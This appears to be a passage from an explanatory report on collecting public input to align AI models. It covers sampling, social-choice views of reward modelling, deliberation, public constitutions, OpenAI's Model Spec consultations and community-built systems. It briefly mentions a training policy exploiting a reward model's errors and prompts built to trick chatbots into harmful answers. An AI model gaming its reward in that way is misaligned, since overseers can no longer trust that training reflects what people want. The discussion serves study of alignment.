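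The third way is to let anyone report a problem. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that people who interact with a system report when they think something has gone wrong, and that evaluators combine the reports over time. This can uncover problems that no researcher thought to ask about. But people have to notice the problem and bother to report it, and evaluators can learn little from fifty reports unless they know how many people used the system.

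Whom to ask depends on the purpose. To estimate how many passengers want a well-lit route, a self-driving car company needs a random sample of people who travel at night. To find out what can go wrong on such a journey, it might learn more from a few wheelchair users and night-shift nurses. Cyclists whom its cars endanger may also have a right to be heard.

### How the sample changes the result

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first wrote down how they thought an AI model should behave, then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The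 British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The full group was more white, Western and educated than the world's population, and everyone spoke English.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell four places when the researchers counted only people in the United States, and another rose seven places among people in Africa. The topic also mattered, since one model did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones. People disagreed even when they had asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. The models are now long out of date, but there is little reason to think newer ones would please everyone equally.

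Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew people at random, found the model that those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited the rest of the sample. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that other people liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average, but suited people who were not white less well.

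A good sample also doesn't guarantee a model that most people want. When the most popular model appeared alongside three others picked at random, an American participant had a 45% chance of rating it highest, compared with 25% if ratings were random.

### What people have to choose from

People can only choose from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, people's choices between them will not reveal who wanted a religious one, however many comparisons are collected.

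The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the answers, two to express opposite values and one to strike a balance. The fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama. Most of the prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, and nearly all the models' English answers favoured secular values and self-expression. The range of these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure is approximate because another AI model classified the answers and because it excludes the times when people chose the Llama default.

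Developers usually generate the answers for a comparison independently of one another. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. The share rose to 60% when they asked each model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values.

To test whether this affects training, they had an AI judge choose the answers to PRISM's prompts that best fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers learned almost nothing about that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat their original versions roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that models can learn a consistent preference from varied answers, but not how well the method captures the less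 consistent preferences of real people.

The researchers used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written reason. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their judgements differed, whereas each prompt in PRISM had one annotator. Even the varied answers may lack something that matters to people. For example, four varied answers about travel might contrast thrift with comfort but leave out street lighting.

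### How a reward model counts votes

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that reward modelling is a form of voting, because when annotators disagree, a reward model has to combine their preferences into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual method ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

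The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry formula fits scores. Each comparison pushes two scores apart, and at the best fit the pushes on every answer cancel out. If annotators see all pairs equally often, each answer's predicted wins must then equal its actual wins. For an answer with score s, the predicted number is

W(s) = Σ exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(r(b))]

where the sum runs over all the answers b and r(b) is the score of each. (An answer's tie with itself counts as half a win.) W rises with s, so the answer with more actual wins always gets the higher score.

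Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a walk to the bus and the bus to a taxi, while the other 40 prefer the bus, then the taxi, then the walk. The walk gets 60 points against each alternative, for a total of 120. The bus gets 40 points against the walk and 100 against the taxi, for a total of 140. The reward model therefore scores the bus highest, even though 60 people would rather walk. Without the taxi, the walk would have come first. The choice of which answers to compare can change the winner as well as hide what people want.

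Many voting rules have this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings can avoid it and also meet a few other basic conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that Arrow's conditions don't carry over exactly to RLHF, but argues that every way of combining people's preferences still involves a value judgement.

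The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 walkers claimed to prefer the taxi to the bus, the bus would drop to 80 points, the taxi would rise to 100 and the walk would win with 120. Annotators paid by the hour have little to gain from lying, but people who have to live with the result might gain more. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), researchers have proposed a training method that approximately removes the incentive to lie.

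### Small gains and large losses

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. Suppose an answer makes 60 people better off by 1 each and 40 people worse off by 5 each, compared with an alternative that changes nothing. If everyone picks what is better for them, the answer wins 60–40 and its reward is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, a policy that starts out giving the two answers equally often ends up giving the winner 98% of the time. Yet the winner's total effect on the 100 people is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140.

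Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a few low-income students may lose their chance of affording college.

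Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons do not generally contain enough information to work out which answer is best on average. A developer could ask for ratings instead, as Kirk and colleagues did. But two people who like an answer equally may rate it 80 and 60, and the total of −140 only makes sense if a loss of 5 means the same for everyone. Giving more weight to strong feelings could also give more influence to a small group with dangerous wishes. The Borda count limits that influence because it tends to play down extreme preferences, but this also hurts the students who need the grant.

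A partial remedy is to have the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign to developers that annotators' choices depend on something missing from the data, such as their income. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that combined choices based on helpfulness with choices based on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13% of these prompts. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

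### How far training can fall short of the best average

Real people do not always choose the answer that is better for them, which helps because their votes then partly reflect how much they gain or lose. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who gains 1 from an answer picks it 73% of the time, and someone who loses 5 picks it less than 1% of the time. In the 60–40 example, the harmful answer would then lose with 44% of the votes. But someone who loses 5 already votes against the answer almost every time, so someone who loses 50 has little more influence. If 80 people gain 1 and 20 people lose 5, the answer wins with 59% of the votes despite a total loss of 20.

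Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define *distortion* as the best average value that a policy could achieve, divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible. Every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a number c measures how consistently people choose what they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

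(c/2) · (1 + e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻ᶜ)

however many people take part. With c = 1, someone choosing between their best and worst possible answers picks the best 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. With c = 5, they pick it 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.53. Consistent choices make the problem worse because they carry less information about how much people care.

To see why, let c = 5 and suppose that about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Nearly all of the first group vote for the special answer and a smaller majority of the second group vote against it, so every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50–50. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but no method can tell from the votes which answer is special.

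Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this limit. If nothing restricts how far the policy may move from the starting model, its distortion for large c is at least about twice the limit. With a restriction, distortion can grow exponentially with c when people mostly compare answers that the trained model will rarely give. Suppose, again with c = 5, that 97% of people value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Against C, B wins 3.6% of the time and A wins 3.2%, so if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model will score B above A. If the starting model almost never gives C and the policy has to stay close to it, training will favour B over A, even though B is worth 0.03 on average and A is worth 0.19, and 71% of people would pick A over B in a direct comparison. Reusing comparisons collected for a different model could create this kind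 of mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons do match the starting model.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses direct comparisons instead of scoring each answer. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. In the example it would favour A. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method always achieves the best possible guarantee.

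These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) turned 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees into simulated comparisons. They assumed that everyone always chose the coffee they had rated higher, in which case the theory allows unlimited distortion. Nash learning served everyone the same mix of coffees, and its distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28. Serving the coffees at random did better for that group (1.12), because the mix that suited the whole population suited some groups badly. A new method that served different mixes to groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise did best, at 1.08, but it needs to know which groups each user belongs to.

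### Voting and deliberation

Deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds before a vote counts their preferences. In the 60–40 example, one of the 40 could explain how the answer would harm her, and some of the 60, who gain little from it, might accept a different one. Her explanation would also convey how strongly she feels, which a comparison leaves out. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) argues that voting should be the last step of a public decision and should not replace deliberation. It cites theoretical work in which adding deliberation to a voting rule can reduce distortion.

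Experiments also suggest that deliberation helps with factual questions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes earlier research in which the average of estimates agreed on by small groups was more accurate than the average of independent guesses. Researchers can check an estimate of a tower's height against its actual height, but when a group agrees on what a chatbot should say about abortion, it is harder to tell whether its members learned something or the quieter ones gave up.

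Consensus can also hide how many people disagreed. Suppose a fifth of the public holds a minority view, and researchers divide a random sample into groups of three. If each group reports its majority view, only about 10% of groups will report the minority view, half its true share. In just over half of the groups, nobody will hold it. The groups in Arzberger and colleagues' diary study each worked on a single kind of misalignment, so we can learn little from their designs about the problems they set aside.

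People may also agree on wording that they understand differently. P7's group agreed that AI should take care with vulnerable people, but its members might have disagreed about the hospital team that studies patients in crisis. A facilitator could find out by asking each member separately about that case.

AI models now help run deliberations, so more people can take part. The Habermas Machine writes statements for a group based on its members' opinions and revises them in response to criticism. According to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But people might also like a statement because it avoids the point in dispute. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models under-represent minority views and change with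 the order of the contributions. Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, avoids some of these problems but doesn't let participants discuss the statements.

As a simple precaution, researchers can ask people to write down their views privately before and after the discussion. They can then see who changed their mind, and publish the remaining disagreement alongside the consensus. Kirk and colleagues likewise recommend being open about individual disagreements before deciding how to combine people's views.

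### Matching the norms of a community

A developer could try to follow each community's norms instead of settling on one answer for everybody. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well 17 language models can do this. Its 12,149 items come from 6,919 Reddit communities. For each item, the model reads a community profile that another model wrote from popular posts and comments, then must pick the comment the community liked best, usually out of about four.

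The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models did even worse at ranking all the comments by popularity, where the best model's rank correlation was 0.17 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Recognising a community from its votes is evidently much easier than predicting what it will like, since GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84% of the time.

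The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Upvotes are also a rough measure of a community's values, because people upvote jokes and tend to see early comments first. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate how many people voted each way.

The models were less accurate for small communities than for large ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use such models to protect minorities. The models that Lin and Wei tested with varying detail about the community did better with a written summary than with only basic facts about the forum, and better still with its members' actual conversations.

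## Turning public input into written rules for a model

Developers can also ask the public for rules and train a model on the resulting text. Anthropic calls such a text a *constitution* and the training method Constitutional AI. In the first stage, the model drafts an answer to a difficult prompt, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons in fitting a reward model, and the rest of the training works like RLHF. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, saw a chance to involve the public in writing the principles, because whoever writes them can steer the model directly.

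### From votes to a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic tried to turn public input into rules for a model in 2023, with 1,002 American adults. Participants used the Polis platform to vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in earlier trials without examples had often been confused. Seven of these were inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

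Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This was a sensible technical decision, but it meant the public could comment only on how the chatbot answers, not on what else the company should build.

The next step was to decide which statements had enough support. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for *group-aware consensus*:

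GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. Suppose 80% of participants are in group A and 20% are in group B. If everyone in group A agrees with a statement but only half of group B does, overall support is 90% but the score is 0.5. A small group can therefore block a statement that the majority likes.

This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many other statements, so that the software puts them in their own group. Suppose 5% of participants have a disability and are spread evenly over both groups. If they all object to a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

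The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which they call the Standard constitution. They then added the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length and density. This put the threshold at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below the threshold. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold was correct. They could also have kept every statement and had the judge use the popular ones more often.

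### What the rewording changed

Three researchers merged similar statements, and the team then reworded the results to fit a template. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as little of the wording as they could, but the template turned standards into comparisons. An answer can satisfy the original statement by being respectful enough. Under the new version, a polite answer loses to a more deferential one, with no limit to keep deference from becoming flattery. The template weakens prohibitions, however, because a judge told to choose the less insulting answer has to reward one even when both are insulting.

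Merging also removed information about how much people cared, because an idea that dozens of people had proposed counted the same as an idea from one person. The researchers did this on purpose, since people may have repeated an idea only because they had not seen someone else's version. But the finished constitution gave every principle equal weight and included no guidance on conflicts. For example, answers should be clear and concise but also give information that reflects all sides of a situation, and the model has no rule for which matters more when a question is complicated.

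Participants voted on general statements without seeing any answers a model might give. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the votes could therefore hide disagreement about how to apply the statements. The procedure also did not let participants check the reworded principles or try the trained model, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised either as what they had asked for.

### How the trained model differed

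The team trained one model on the Public constitution and another on the Standard one, and kept everything else the same. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human comparisons, so the public's rules shaped only part of the training. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The Public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

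| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores predict how often one side beats another, so a gap of 22 means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. The last measure is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model that gap favours. Either way, the public's rules caused little or no loss of ability or helpfulness.

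The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models would fall back on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information to answer. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principles on accessibility may explain the disability result, but they didn't train another model without those principles to check. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

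On questions from American opinion surveys, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it was probably doing what the public had asked, since participants wanted a chatbot to be impartial. People don't necessarily want an AI model to share their opinions, so a model that follows their rules can score worse on a test of whether it does.

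The Public model gave more information in response to factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written these prompts to bring out differences, so the results do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

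Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well a model followed its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) measured this for 16 models by using AI judges to check the models' answers against their developers' published rules. With judges from the same developer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, such as the one against political manipulation. These models are now old, and a judge may overlook the same problems as a model from the same company. Still, a model may not follow a rule even when the rule accurately records what the public wants.

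### Starting from answers instead of principles

OpenAI instead had people react to specific answers. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. Three of the answers represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI later reused the prompts for CoVal, its dataset on criteria for good answers.

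OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. Participants did not have to read the Spec. On average, they agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

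Four answers form six pairs. If the 80% refers to pairs, slightly more than one pair per set was ranked in the opposite order on average, and random guessing would have scored 50%. The figure may also overstate the Spec's contribution, because OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from that earlier training.

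OpenAI then tried two ways to turn the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposal if the new rankings were closer to people's. One version read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another read one conversation at a time to catch subtler problems. Their proposals overlapped a good deal.

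In the second route, a researcher read people's rankings and explanations and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated route had missed. The post does not describe the conversation, but a search for better agreement with the rankings could miss such a sign. People may all prefer the gentler answer without mentioning suicide. A rule in favour of gentle answers would then match their rankings as well as a rule about suicidal intent, and the researcher would have had to work out why people preferred the gentler answer.

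One case can't show how often this happens, and the researcher could also have read too much into what people wrote. But the automated route has another weakness. It selects rules by their effect on one model's rankings, so a rule can succeed because of a quirk in how that model reads it, much as a policy can exploit a reward model's errors. OpenAI found that the results could change with the model used. The researcher-led route avoids some of this but would be impractical with many more participants. A sensible compromise would be for a model to sort the disagreements and a researcher to read those that involve possible danger, though the model could miss the same hints.

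OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. It acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted them, and that to find out, it would need to ask them about both the proposed rule and its effect on the model.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording appears in the October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025). The change makes the rule clearer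 but permits little that the old wording did not.

OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change, saying it needed more research and better safeguards. The October 2025 version still restricted both.

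The public therefore had the most influence where it already agreed with the company. OpenAI had said openly that it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which users and developers cannot override.

### Asking for reasons and asking particular communities

Polis collects votes on short statements, and OpenAI's exercise collected reactions to single answers. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, 2024) proposes a method that tries to identify the values behind such judgements. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI model should respond to a difficult personal question, and keeps asking until the participant describes what the model should pay attention to. The chatbot writes this up as a card. Participants then read about someone who used to act on one card and now acts on another, and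 judge whether that person has become wiser. These judgements become arrows between cards, forming a network called a *moral graph*.

For the travel assistant that advises people on getting home at night, one card might be about keeping the traveller out of danger, and another about helping her judge which routes she is comfortable with. If 60 people start with the first card and 20 with the second, the first ranks higher by a simple count. But if most of the 60 think moving from the first card to the second is a gain in wisdom, the second ranks higher in the graph. A minority can win this way by persuading others, which it cannot do under group-aware consensus.

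Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often rose towards the top of the final graph, although nobody had designated them as experts. About 89% of participants considered the graph fair, even if their value had not won. That is encouraging, but people can think a procedure fair and still dislike the answers a model gives under it. The method also relies on a chatbot to put people's values into words, and it assumes that people who disagree can recognise greater wisdom in each other's positions.

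To develop STELA, a process published in the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind held group discussions with four historically under-represented communities in the United States. Participants discussed text that language models had written and what they considered acceptable. The researchers then derived norms from these discussions. Because each community met separately, its members could raise a concern with the researchers without first persuading a majority of the public.

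A national vote with an 85% threshold will mostly select rules that hardly anyone opposes, such as being respectful. A community discussion can reveal a harm that most people have never noticed, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the public would accept a rule against it. Developers could put rules against such harms to a wider vote, but they would then have to decide what to do when the majority rejects a rule that the community needs. Klingefjord's group and the STELA researchers studied the norms people expressed, but did not test how a model trained on them would behave.

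### Who has the final say

Neither company let the public decide what went into its products. Participants in the Polis exercise had real influence over an experimental model, because the researchers followed a fixed procedure even where the result differed from Anthropic's own rules. For Claude 3, a commercial model released in March 2024, Anthropic's documentation says the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its constitution.

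The companies also wrote the main documents of 2026 themselves. In January, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations may help a model in situations that no rule covers, but they make the 2023 procedure harder to repeat. Researchers could add a popular one-line rule to a list, but to revise an explanation they would need to know people's reasons, which votes do not record.

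OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what both allow. OpenAI invites the public to comment on the values and trade-offs. Its earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* described its public-input research as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

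Users have considerable say over the answers they receive. If a user has mentioned that she wants predictable working hours, the model may consider this when helping her compare job offers, provided it states the assumption and lets her correct it. The Spec also warns against treating a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Critics of public consultation similarly ask companies not to treat predictions of what the public would decide as decisions the public has made.

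Their criticism goes back at least to Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban programmes for the American government. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969, describes eight rungs. On the lowest two, officials manipulate people or try to cure them of their objections. On the next three, officials inform people, consult them, or give a few of them seats on a committee that others control. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism, because people can speak but cannot make officials act on what they hear. Citizens have power only on the top three rungs, where they share it, hold most of it, or take charge.

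OpenAI's exercise was consultation in this sense, because participants gave their views and the company decided what to do with them. The company published its data, which suggestions it declined, and why. Outsiders can therefore criticise the decisions, which many consultations do not allow, but they could not reverse them.

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, describe the danger as "participation-washing", in which a company presents people's involvement as evidence that a system is fair or legitimate even though those people had no real power over it. They also point out that people who label data or use a product already take part in building AI systems, often without recognition or fair pay. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?*, warn that companies can co-opt participation, and that including people in a project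 does not by itself give them influence over it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an exercise like theirs could distract from the public's lack of say in how AI companies are run.

The developers reply that participants see only part of the problem. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and whether the change was practical. People who rank four answers to a single prompt have little reason to think about these questions.

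An example in the October 2025 Spec shows why that matters. A father of two daughters is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The rule lets the model give general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but not tailored persuasion, because anyone could pretend to be that father, collect the arguments and send them to real fathers of daughters. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with tailoring the arguments, since he asked for them and a single conversation doesn't show the risk, which comes from thousands of them together.

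This is a good reason not to turn survey results directly into rules. It is a weaker reason for the company alone to make the final decision, because the risk of impersonation takes only a few sentences to explain. OpenAI could have gone back to the participants who wanted tailored content, described the problem and asked again. If most had changed their minds, the refusal would have had public support. If not, the company could still have refused, but it would have known that the disagreement was about values rather than missing information. Some risks are harder to explain, especially when the explanation would help someone cause harm, but most of the Spec does not involve such risks.

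### Councils and community ownership

A citizens' council would give people time to consider the rules, which a survey does not. Members are chosen by lottery, like jurors, and paid to hear evidence from the company and its critics before they decide. Aviv Ovadya proposed such assemblies for social media platforms in 2021, and the idea applies easily to a model's rules. To rise above consultation on Arnstein's ladder, the council would need a guarantee that the company will follow its decisions, or at least a legal or contractual penalty if it doesn't.

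OpenAI published its October 2026 Spec only ten weeks after the previous version, and a council that meets for a few weekends could not review every change at that rate. It would have to limit itself to a few lasting questions, such as how far a model may go in political persuasion, and leave the details to the company. Choosing its members is a harder problem. A council of Americans would have no obvious right to decide for users in Kenya, while one drawn from the whole world would struggle to include more than a few people from any one country.

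Communities can also build and own systems. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected some 300 hours of speech in ten days from about 2,500 people who recorded themselves reading Māori phrases. This was enough to train a speech recogniser. Te Hiku Media has refused to give the recordings to outside technology companies, and it licenses their use on terms meant to benefit Māori people. The community can therefore refuse a project, as well as decide what to build and how it should behave.

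A broadcaster can build speech recognition for one language, but it cannot train a leading general-purpose model. A community that wants its own chatbot will usually have to adapt a model whose weights a company has released, and the chatbot will keep much of what it learned in that company's training. The community will also have to settle its own disagreements, since a Māori elder and a teenager may want different things from the same chatbot. Ownership gives them the right to decide between themselves, but it does not give them a method for doing so.

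## Turning people's reasons into rubrics and personal reward models

In 2019, the Pittsburgh food charity 412 Food Rescue tried a method that lets a community settle its own disagreements about an AI system. The charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff had chosen the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients ended up with 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built a numerical model of their own judgement. The models then voted on where each donation should go.

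With a constitution, a judge has to turn the words into scores. The methods in this section produce a score or a yes-or-no reward from the start, but they build it from the reasons people give.

### Letting models of people vote

Earlier interviews had identified the factors that mattered to people, such as travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and software fitted a weight to each factor from the answers. Most participants then wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Of the 15 who compared the two models, 10 chose the fitted one to represent them. On 50 new questions, the fitted models correctly predicted 83% of people's answers on average, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules.

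Comparing organisations and writing a rule could bring out different values in the same person. One staff member thought about daily logistics when she compared organisations, so her fitted model favoured short drives. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She kept the fitted model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he trusted his principles more than his case-by-case choices. Researchers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts choices, but that test would have selected the model he rejected.

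For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. On average, participants chose to give 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organisation. A member of staff sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final decision.

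Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have had about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the staff's own decisions. Donations would also have gone to slightly poorer areas, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Picking eligible organisations at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, but without favouring poorer areas. The researchers did not compare the system with a formula written by the staff alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from participation.

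Seeing one another's models was useful in itself. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave just as much weight to need. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Participants also could not propose alternatives to choosing recipients better, such as giving families money to buy their own food. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines software that assigns students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences in this way can hold back social justice.

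### Criteria from a crowd

OpenAI has since collected reasons from a much larger group. For *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues used the survey of about 1,000 people that had also led to changes in the company's Model Spec. After ranking four answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write and rate their own. A list of criteria for scoring an answer is called a *rubric*. After cleaning, the dataset contained rubrics for 986 prompts, with about 15,000 criteria.

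For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. They negatively rated any hint that poor people are lazy.

To score an answer against the full rubric, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies. Each contribution is

mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

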